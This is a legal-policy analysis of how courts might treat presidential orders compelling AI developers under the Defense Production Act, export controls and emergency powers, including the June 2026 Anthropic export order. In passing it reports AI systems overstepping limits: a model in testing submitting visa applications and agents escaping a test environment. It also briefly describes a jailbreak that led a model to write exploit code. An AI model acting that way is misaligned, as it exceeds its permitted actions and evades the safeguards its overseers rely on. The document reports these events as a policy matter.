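No court has decided whether a president may use the Defense Production Act to make an AI developer do anything for the sake of safety. Trump revoked Biden's order apparently before any court had ruled on its reporting duty, and Hegseth never issued the order he threatened Anthropic with. Any answer is therefore a prediction that has to draw on cases about steel mills, power plants, herring boats, tariffs and, most recently, an oil pipeline.

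It helps to have particular orders in mind. Suppose that in March 2027 the Commerce Secretary sends every large developer one of these:

1. Report the results of any tests you have run on whether your models can attack computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon.
2. Hire an independent auditor by 1 June, and give it access to your models, test results and monitoring logs.
3. Keep your next model off the market until the auditor has confirmed that its safeguards work.

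### How a challenge would run

A developer could sue as soon as it received any of these orders, without first disobeying and waiting to be prosecuted. Rozenshtein expects an AI company to obey under protest while it sues, as the steel companies did in 1952. The developer would sue the Commerce Secretary, because judges are very reluctant to issue orders against a president personally. Anyone else who sued would have to show that the order harmed them in some concrete way, as a customer could if its contract depended on the delayed model.

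A formal order is easier to challenge than informal pressure. The Cato Institute complains that a company cannot turn to the courts when officials don't have to publish their reasons. That criticism applies to informal pressure such as a threatening phone call, but a judge can compare a written order with the statute.

The case could take months, so a lot depends on whether a judge suspends the order in the meantime. The judge would ask whether the company will probably win, whether it would suffer harm that money can't repair, and how that harm compares with the harm a suspension would do to the government and the public. In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that government operation of the steel mills would cause damage too difficult to measure, which helped the companies get an early ruling.

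However, early court rulings against the government may be suspended while it appeals. A judge blocked the steel seizure on 30 April 1952, and an appeals court suspended the ruling the same day. The Supreme Court decided the case only 55 days after the seizure. In the tariff litigation, a judge ruled against Trump on 29 May 2025, but that ruling was on hold within days, as was a similar one from the trade court, according to the Federalist Society. The Supreme Court did not rule until 20 February 2026. By then the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

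Unlike tariffs, which the government can refund, a nine-month delay to a developer can't be undone. If Fist and colleagues are right about the pace of progress, AI's cyber capabilities would almost double twice in that time. A ban on release is also awkward to suspend, because if a judge lifted it, the company could publish the model's weights before the appeal, and nobody could recall them. Appeals judges might therefore keep the ban in place simply to preserve their ability to decide the case. So a president could eventually lose in court and still delay a model for most of a year.

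### Presidential power without a statute

In April 1952, during the Korean War and a few hours before a national steel strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The Defense Production Act still allowed the president to requisition property, but Truman didn't use that power. The government called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming", according to the Supreme Court opinion published on FindLaw. It relied instead on the president's general powers under the Constitution.

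The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman on 2 June (Annenberg Classroom's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*). Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power. He also noted that Congress had refused in 1947 to let the government seize businesses to settle strikes. In a concurring opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will.

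An order to an AI developer would be easier to defend than Truman's because it would cite a statute, but only if the Act covers the order. Otherwise, the president has no more authority than Truman had, and perhaps less, because Congress let the requisition power expire a year after the steel case. The risk that the Act doesn't apply is small for the reporting order, since a section of the Act is devoted to that subject, but it is probably the biggest problem for the ban on release.

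A developer might also make the weaker argument that Congress, by not passing the AI Kill Switch Act, has refused to let officials stop dangerous models. Congress voted down the seizure power in 1947, but this bill is still in committee, which shows very little about what Congress wants. The argument would be stronger if the House rejected the bill next year.

Black's opinion leaves a president almost no room to act without a statute, even in a true emergency such as AI agents disabling power stations. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who joined the opinion, thought the matter "more complicated and flexible" than Black made it sound. A judge might well let a shutdown order stand for a few days during an actual attack, but that would not help a president who wanted a standing rule.

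### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, courts sometimes refuse to read vague statutory language as granting a power of vast economic or political significance, and instead require clear authorization from Congress. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to base emission limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction", and the agency interpreted this as allowing it to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that Congress had not clearly given it that power.

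The U.S. Supreme Court's tariff ruling, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), is closer to the present problem because it concerned a president's use of an emergency law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" the "importation" of property. Trump used it to put tariffs of at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. Six justices held that those words do not authorize tariffs.

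Only three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, rejected the government's claim that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, quoting Robert Jackson's remark in the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, and Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented. Lawfare describes this as a three-way split over the doctrine, and The Regulatory Review's article argues that the doctrine now looks more tenuous. Still, a majority applied it to another emergency statute in 2023, when it struck down Biden's plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt.

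Roberts considered how much was at stake, whether presidents had used the law this way before, and how Congress normally grants the power in question. Applied to the three orders, the first two of those considerations give quite different results:

- The reporting order would cost little, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has surveyed other industries under the same section for years.
- The audit order would cost more, though probably not enough to count as a major question by itself. The company's better point is that no president has used the Act to make a business hire its own inspector.
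- The ban on release would give the president control over when some of the world's most valuable companies may sell their main product. Nobody seems to have used the Act for anything like this, and Roberts treated half a century without a single tariff under IEEPA as a telling sign.

The government has a good answer in the Defense Production Act's wording. In the tariff case, it cited an older decision about a trade law that lets the president "take such action" as he "deems necessary" to adjust imports. The Court replied that IEEPA has no such "sweeping, discretion-conferring language". The Defense Production Act's allocation power does, so government lawyers would surely quote that passage of the opinion. A developer would reply that the trade law also mentions duties explicitly, while the allocation power mentions neither audits nor safety.

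The government could add that the tariff case was about taxation, and that an audit requirement is not a tax. The Constitution assigns taxation to Congress, and Roberts said it called for particular care. As Rozenshtein points out, Congress clearly meant the Defense Production Act to authorize some compulsion, so the argument would be about how much it authorizes.

A moderate safety order could win five votes even if Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett all objected. Gorsuch complained that Kagan and Sotomayor had once read a workplace-safety law broadly enough to allow a vaccine mandate for 84 million Americans. The three dissenters in the tariff case were willing to read an emergency law broadly for a president who cited foreign threats. But these past positions don't settle how the five would vote on a safety order, and the dissenters might be less receptive to one that regulates American companies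 at home.

Chachko, in *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law*, thinks the major questions doctrine is a poor tool for interpreting emergency statutes. Almost every response to a real emergency is "major", and Congress writes these laws vaguely because it can't foresee what will happen. She would have judges ask whether a narrower statute normally governs the subject. If one does, they should presume that the president can't use a broad emergency power to get around it. Several trade laws, for instance, already limited tariffs, and Trump had used an emergency power to get around them.

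AI safety orders would fare better under her test than under the major questions doctrine, because the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law for a president to get around. That could change quickly. If Congress passed a law that required annual reports from developers and deliberately left out audits, a president who then ordered audits under the 1950 Act would be acting much as Trump did with his tariffs.

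### How much judges defer

For forty years, courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case whose facts are closely relevant here. A fisheries agency had required herring boats to carry independent observers and pay up to about $710 a day for them. The statute allowed observers but did not clearly say that these boats had to pay. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, and sent the case back to the lower courts to do so.

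An AI auditor paid by the company would resemble the observers that fishing companies had to pay for in *Loper Bright*. Under that decision, courts would not have to defer to Commerce's view that a power to "require such reports" includes making a company commission one, though a judge might find its reasoning persuasive. But the Court accepted that Congress can leave a decision to an official's discretion, with judges enforcing only the limits. The words "in his discretion" in section 705 seem to let the president decide how much information he needs, but not whether an audit counts as information.

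Courts have also given the government fairly wide latitude when it used similar powers to manage supply. In *L.P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944), the government had barred a heating-oil dealer from the trade for about a year for selling fuel without collecting ration coupons. The law behind the ban let the president allocate materials on whatever conditions he thought necessary, in nearly the same words as the 1950 Act. The Supreme Court upheld the ban because keeping oil away from a dealer that misdirected it helped distribute a scarce supply. In 1976 a federal appeals court held that an aircraft maker could be excused for late deliveries to an airline because it had put military orders first during the Vietnam War, even where officials had requested that priority only informally.

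*Steuart* is probably the best precedent for a ban on release, since it shows that allocation can include ordering a company to stop selling. But the Court warned that a ban for reasons unrelated to distribution would be a different matter. A ban on releasing a dangerous model may fall into that category, because the model isn't scarce and keeping it off the market doesn't leave more of it for anyone else.

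The most recent test involves Sable Offshore, a Houston oil company that wanted to restart pipelines on the California coast. The pipelines had been idle since a large spill in 2015, and state regulators would not approve the restart. In March 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the Act to order Sable to begin production, and the Justice Department issued an opinion defending his power to do so, according to KEYT's *Judge upholds injunction despite forced restart of local oil production* (2026).

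Two judges disagreed about whether the order overrides state law. In April, state judge Donna Geck kept an injunction against the restart in place and wrote that nothing permits a company under such an order "to violate other laws" (Los Angeles Times' *Judge rebukes Trump-backed plan that bypasses state authority* (2026)). In August, federal judge Stephen Wilson held that the order overrides any state law that conflicts with Sable's ability to run the onshore pipeline (Los Angeles Times' *Judge allows controversial oil company to continue pumping, strips California of oversight* (2026)). He also rejected California's argument that the government had not shown facts to justify using the Act (Santa Barbara Independent's *Trump White House Trumps State of California in Fight over Sable Offshore* (2026)).

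Wilson's ruling helps a president who wants judges to accept his account of a national need. It is weaker support for a safety order, because Sable was eager to obey, whereas a developer under a safety order would be fighting it, and because Wright told Sable to produce more, which is the Act's main purpose. Observers expected an appeal, and a higher court may disagree with Wilson.

The ruling could even help a president who wants fewer safeguards. If he ordered a developer to deliver a model immediately, he might claim that the order overrode an Illinois audit that would delay delivery. But Wilson kept the state's safety requirements for the pipeline and only moved their enforcement to a federal agency. He also fined Sable almost $1.5 million for violating the court decree that governed the restart.

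Courts also often defer to the executive on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did when it upheld Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon contracts. Chachko argues that this deference has weakened as presidents have used emergency laws against domestic companies, which can afford good lawyers and have full constitutional rights. A frontier developer would have the same advantages in challenging an order.

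### Models and safety reports as speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to silence it, so a developer could object to the reporting order. That objection would be hard to win if the order required only facts. Businesses routinely file tax returns and accident reports, and the Supreme Court held in *Zauderer* (1985) that the government may require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising without meeting the strictest test. A statement that a model completed four of ten simulated attacks is factual, even if it embarrasses the developer.

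A court might block an order that required a developer to give opinions rather than facts, such as whether its model was "biased" or "harmful to society". In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce the risk. The court thought this forced companies to give opinions on a contested subject and made them act as censors, even though the reports would have gone to the state and not to the public. Commerce would do better to ask what the company tested, how it ran the tests, and what the results were.

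The audit order raises less of a speech problem, because the auditor does most of the speaking and the company mainly provides access to its systems. Requiring the company to publish the auditor's criticisms under its name would be legally riskier.

Withholding a model is harder to classify, because it is unclear how far a model counts as speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about a mathematician who needed an export license to publish encryption software. A trial judge treated his source code as speech, but the appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the version that only a machine reads. Weights are more like object code, since no person can read billions of numbers. A developer that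 publishes weights so that other researchers can study them would have a stronger First Amendment claim than one that sells access to a chatbot.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects text that people use a model to write, so a ban on releasing a model would keep a tool for speech from millions of people. Rozenshtein raises the related argument that if a company's choices about how to train its model are editorial, an order to retrain the model would compel the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court recognized in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic selection of content is expression, but several justices questioned how far that principle extends.

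Mark and Scher still expect courts to allow a system in which a regulator approves models before release, provided it has proper procedures. The usual model for those procedures is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that licensed films. The Supreme Court held that the board had to decide within a short, fixed time and bear the burden of justifying any ban in court, and that the court had to rule promptly. Title I of the Act contains none of these safeguards. Commerce could write some of them into the order, but it can't require judges to rule promptly. An order that stopped researchers from publishing a paper would face a far stricter test, requiring proof of a direct, immediate and irreparable danger.

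National security can outweigh speech claims, particularly when Congress has acted. Courts blocked Trump's orders against TikTok in 2020, which Chachko attributes to IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. Congress then passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld it without dissent in January 2025. The government's concern about China was much the same in both cases, but in the second it had a statute written for the purpose. A president using the Defense Production Act to restrict AI models would not have such a statute.

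### Property and fair procedure

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Collecting test results is unlikely to be a taking, but disclosing them might be. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe compensation for revealing trade secrets it had promised to protect. The Act contains a similar promise about confidential information, with an exception for national defense.

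An audit raises a harder question, which is whether requiring a developer to admit an auditor takes its property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken property by giving union organizers a right to enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. It made an exception for reasonable health and safety inspections that come with a license or some other benefit. That exception may not apply here, because a developer doesn't need a license to train a model, as a nuclear plant does to operate. Commerce might avoid the problem by letting the auditor work remotely or by making access part of a purchase.

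A temporary ban on release would probably not automatically require the government to pay the company compensation. In 2002 the Supreme Court declined to treat a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking. Judges would weigh the company's loss, its reasonable expectations and the reason for the ban, and a six-month delay to fix a proven fault would look reasonable. The normal remedy for a taking is money, so a takings claim seldom stops an order. The steel case was unusual because the Court doubted that the companies could recover compensation for a seizure that no law had authorized.

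Due process is a more practical threat, especially if an order names one company. The government generally has to tell the company what it is accused of and let it respond, and Judge Lin ruled against the Pentagon partly because it had denied Anthropic that chance. A rule covering every developer above a published threshold usually requires no individual hearings. In an emergency, the hearing can come after the order, as the Supreme Court accepted in 1981 for orders closing dangerous mines. Because willful disobedience can be a crime, the order must also be clear enough to obey. An order to "give the auditor these logs by 1 June" would meet that standard, unlike one to "make sure the model is safe".

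Mark and Scher consider the due process risk for an approval system negligible. They advise regulators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when in a model's development that entitlement begins. That advice is sensible for a system Congress has designed, but a secretary improvising under a 1950 statute could easily get it wrong.

### The three orders compared

The percentages below are rough guesses at how likely each order would be to survive a full challenge if it were competently drafted and had a real defense purpose. No court has ruled on any of these orders.

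| Order | Most serious objection | Government's best answer | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report test results | The questions regulate safety and don't study defense industry | The Act expressly allows compulsory reports, and these are facts | About 80% |
| Submit to an outside audit | A power to require reports doesn't include making a company hire an inspector | The audit produces information the armed forces need | About 25% as a general order, 55% as a term of a government purchase |
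| Withhold a model from release | The Act is for supplying things, and a ban is a major question with no clear authorization | The allocation power allows any condition the president deems necessary | About 10% |

The reporting order is also supported by a lenient precedent, *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), in which the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand reports from salt producers to check that they were obeying an order. The Court required only that the inquiry be within the agency's authority, that the demand not be too vague, and that the information be reasonably relevant. Most of the remaining 20% comes from the first condition, since officials might again talk about enforcing safety standards that no law has set. If a few questions went too far, a judge could strike those and leave the rest.

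The audit order is the closest case. A court would decide it mainly on the ordinary meaning of the Act, so a company might win without raising the major questions doctrine or the First Amendment. Attaching the audit to a genuine purchase roughly doubles the odds that a court would uphold it, because buyers often inspect what they buy.

Mark and Scher take a similar view of bans on release. They think a government approval system for models would need new legislation, though they allow that emergency powers might be enough in a true emergency. The 10% estimate could perhaps rise to a third if agents running on a particular model had just attacked a power grid, and Commerce banned only that model for two weeks and attached its evidence to the order. Few judges would want to lift that ban on the second day, and it would probably expire before a higher court could hear the case.

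## Whether other emergency powers already make "voluntary" commitments binding

A president may not need the Defense Production Act or a favorable court ruling to have a say over AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about exports, and the company took two of the world's most capable models offline everywhere the same day. If the government can do that, perhaps it can already enforce the White House pledges, because developers that remember the June shutdown will keep their "voluntary" promises without an order. The events of 2026 support part of this claim.

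### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday, 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners that use it to defend computer systems. The next day Dario Amodei, its chief executive, published an essay calling for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026).

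Meanwhile, Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a prompting technique that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The Commerce Department's letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. It required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to any foreign person, including a customer in France, a French student in Ohio and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter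 gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described the jailbreak only verbally.

The government blames the export controls on Anthropic's response. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours.

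Anthropic says the jailbreak was minor. It reports that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its older Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the order kept almost nothing from attackers. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and Rasser notes that the technical details of Amazon's claims remain unclear and that it is also unclear whether any third party had validated them.

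Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. According to Slaughter and May, more than 100 US organizations and agencies were approved. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Although the legal restriction had ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to its other partners, in the US and abroad.

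Commerce dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own post lists four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the testing.
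- It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other companies toward a shared, voluntary standard for testing and security.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also says the federal testing office CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick instead described the two weeks of work as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

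The commitments on testing and information sharing repeat, in more detail, promises that Anthropic made in 2023. The added detail is probably the best evidence that an export threat can strengthen a voluntary pledge. These commitments are also firmer than the 2026 accord, since they use "will" where the accord mostly uses "should". But they set no dates, and Anthropic's post leaves open who decides whether a model is advanced enough to qualify. None of the four commitments requires an auditor from outside both the company and the government.

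### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce restrict exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. It isn't strictly an emergency law, because Commerce can act without the president declaring an emergency. Commerce often regulates by publishing a rule, but it can also privately "inform" one company that a particular export needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce regularly sends these "is-informed" letters to stop chip sales to particular customers in China. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

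The letter could apply to people inside the United States under the "deemed export" rule. If an Indian engineer in California receives controlled technology, the law can treat that as an export to India. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy at the State Department and the White House, told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from this rule because of the cost to American business.

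Fable 5's users probably did not receive any technology in this sense. A customer in Toronto types a question and gets an answer, while the model stays on Anthropic's servers. Rasser cites a Harvard Law Review analysis that similarly says the software never leaves the country when foreigners use models hosted in America.

BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, advised in three opinions that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, cites these opinions, which date from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Its sponsors presumably think BIS lacks that power now.

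The government has a stronger case on the danger. The letter relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule against exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Chinese or Russian spies would plainly want a model that finds unknown software flaws, and Mayer Brown accepts that the concern had a factual basis. But the military-intelligence rule names particular countries, so it doesn't readily justify cutting off a Canadian programmer.

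A narrower order would have been easier to defend. If a model gave a foreign user detailed instructions for making a controlled item, the answer might count as technology, even though the model itself was not transferred. That argument would support requiring a license for certain uses of a model, but not for uses such as proofreading a letter.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued over the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, and it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority and asked the judge to set the order aside. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared that the government could do the same to other developers,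 such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported that Legion dropped its claims in early July because Commerce had withdrawn the order. No court has decided whether Commerce may send such a letter, so it could send a similar one at any time.

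A future challenger would also have a harder time than usual, because the 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution, but it would have trouble winning by arguing only that the decision was hasty or badly explained.

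Anthropic did not sue over the export order, even though it was already in court over its designation as a supply chain risk. It called the order a misunderstanding and later thanked the administration for working to resolve it. Negotiating was probably sensible, since it got Anthropic its models back in 18 days and a lawsuit might have taken months. But a legally doubtful order can work quite well, because the company it hurts most can't wait for a ruling.

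### The review framework under Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" that would stifle innovation. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to complete two tasks. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency had to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities, to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers would show the government those models before release.

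The framework was ready in August. Companies that join would give the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework is formally optional. A developer can decline to join, or join for one model and not the next, and the executive order doesn't require approval for a release or make declining an offense.

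A developer that refuses has to consider that it may get a letter like Anthropic's. Mondaq's *License To Model*, a law firm's article, describes the framework as "voluntary" in quotation marks and "backed by the threat of immediate imposition of export controls". OpenAI's behavior in June supports that description. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. OpenAI complied and announced the limited release on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It described the arrangement as a "short-term step" on the way to wider availability. OpenAI may have agreed with the government about the risk, but it had also just seen what happened to Anthropic.

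The administration told a handful of companies in August that it would not publish the framework. In Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything Biden had done.

"Licensing" is a fair description of the effect if developers feel they must wait until officials are satisfied. But a real licensing law would normally tell applicants what they have to show and how to appeal a refusal. Here a developer can't be sure from public documents whether its model is covered. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who may read it, and whether a company that joins can still share its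 models with other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. A rule against sharing models abroad would remove one of the more independent checks now available, which could matter for safety.

Secrecy also favors large companies, because a start-up can't volunteer for a review whose terms it hasn't seen. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview.

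The government has a reasonable case for keeping part of the system secret. If the National Security Agency published exactly which hacking skills worry it, attackers would learn something, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. But these risks don't explain why the government can't publish how long a review lasts, who conducts it and what happens if a company disagrees with the result.

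### The threat to use export controls again

In October, Michael made the threat fairly explicit in an interview, which The Information reported in *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. He was by then a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's new AI task force. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he said yes when asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line. He pointed to past limits on exporting encryption and said the executive branch had many other tools, including Justice Department enforcement. He also said companies could count on the president "to act with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

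The task force had already issued its own demand that AI companies report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This was the task force's first "action". It was prompted by an Anthropic model in testing, which had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The companies had promised in 2023 to share information about risks with governments, so the demand came close to turning a voluntary commitment into an instruction.

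Michael is responsible both for the government's relationship with the companies and for how they report incidents. Rasser recounts that Michael has called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". A company in a dispute with the Pentagon might therefore hesitate to report its failures frankly to Michael's office.

The threat also has practical limits. It worked so well in June because Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could keep serving Americans under a similar order, although it would lose its foreign revenue. Export rules generally don't cover technology that anyone can freely download, so the threat is probably weakest against developers that release their models openly, whose mistakes are also the hardest to undo.

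Carrying out the threat hurts the government too. Hendrix reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the June order "baffling", partly because it cut off close allies that were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. The order also took a product away from hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's estimate. An official might do that over a suspected cyberweapon, but would be unlikely to do it because a company was six months late in hiring an auditor, so a company that knows this can safely neglect its more routine promises.

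### Emergency economic powers and wartime communications powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) might let a president restrict foreign access to models more directly. Once he has declared an emergency over a threat that comes substantially from abroad, he can block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreigner has an interest. He could use this power to stop a Chinese company from buying access to an American model, or perhaps to make developers verify foreign customers. The main obstacle to using it for safety rules is that both the threat and the property need a foreign connection, which is missing when an American company fails to audit a model it sells to Americans. The Supreme Court's ruling in February that the law does not authorize tariffs also makes new uses of it riskier, and the exemption for informational materials that helped TikTok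 in 2020 might protect some of what a chatbot writes. Ball and Frazier thought courts were unlikely to let the government use IEEPA to force companies into a government review.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (unrelated to section 706 of the Defense Production Act) lets the president close facilities for wire communication, or have the government take them over, if he proclaims a war or a threat of war. He can do the same to radio stations in a wider range of emergencies. A government lawyer might argue that a data center serving a model over the internet is a wire facility, because the law's definition covers equipment and services "incidental" to sending messages. That could conceivably support cutting off a model that was attacking power stations during a war. But Congress was thinking of telephone and radio networks, and Ball and Frazier dismiss this law for the same reason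 they dismiss IEEPA. Even on the broadest reading, the power to close or take over a network doesn't include the power to make its owner hire an auditor.

### Pressure and the three-part test

Under this report's test, a promise is enforceable if there is a legal duty to keep it, someone entitled to check, and a penalty or court order for breach. Export controls supply a very large penalty. A shutdown costs a frontier developer far more than the Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine. Willfully defying an export order can also bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

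These powers are much worse at defining what a company must do. The June letter required a license but didn't mention either White House pledge. Michael's standard is whether a company "cooperates", which could mean reporting an incident, withdrawing a model or accepting the Pentagon's contract terms. A company can't reliably comply with a duty that officials define after the event. The Cato Institute points out that it isn't even clear which agency is supposed to judge whether companies have kept their commitments.

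There is no neutral checker either. CAISI comes closest because it has technical staff and tested Anthropic's safeguards, but it belongs to the department that issued the order. An appeal matters more when the penalty is this large and the duty this vague, though it isn't part of the test. Anthropic's only real recourse in June was to negotiate with the officials who had shut its models down.

The accord's promise of an outside auditor shows the difference. If an official calls a company without an auditor and says the White House is disappointed, the company might hire a friendly consulting firm the following week. The official would have no standard for judging whether the firm is independent and no right to read its report, and the next administration might never call.

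Commerce could do better by using export controls formally. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish a control with technical thresholds, so that every developer knew which models were covered. It could then license foreign access on the condition that an independent evaluator had tested the safeguards against hacking and sent Commerce the results. Breaking a license condition is an export violation, so the testing would become a legal duty backed by a serious penalty. Most large developers would probably accept the condition to keep their foreign customers.

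But this would work only if courts accepted that using a hosted model is an export, or if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act. The condition would also have to address risks from foreign access, such as a hostile government using the model to find software flaws. An audit of whether a model might escape from its developer's test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July, would be much harder to attach to an export license.
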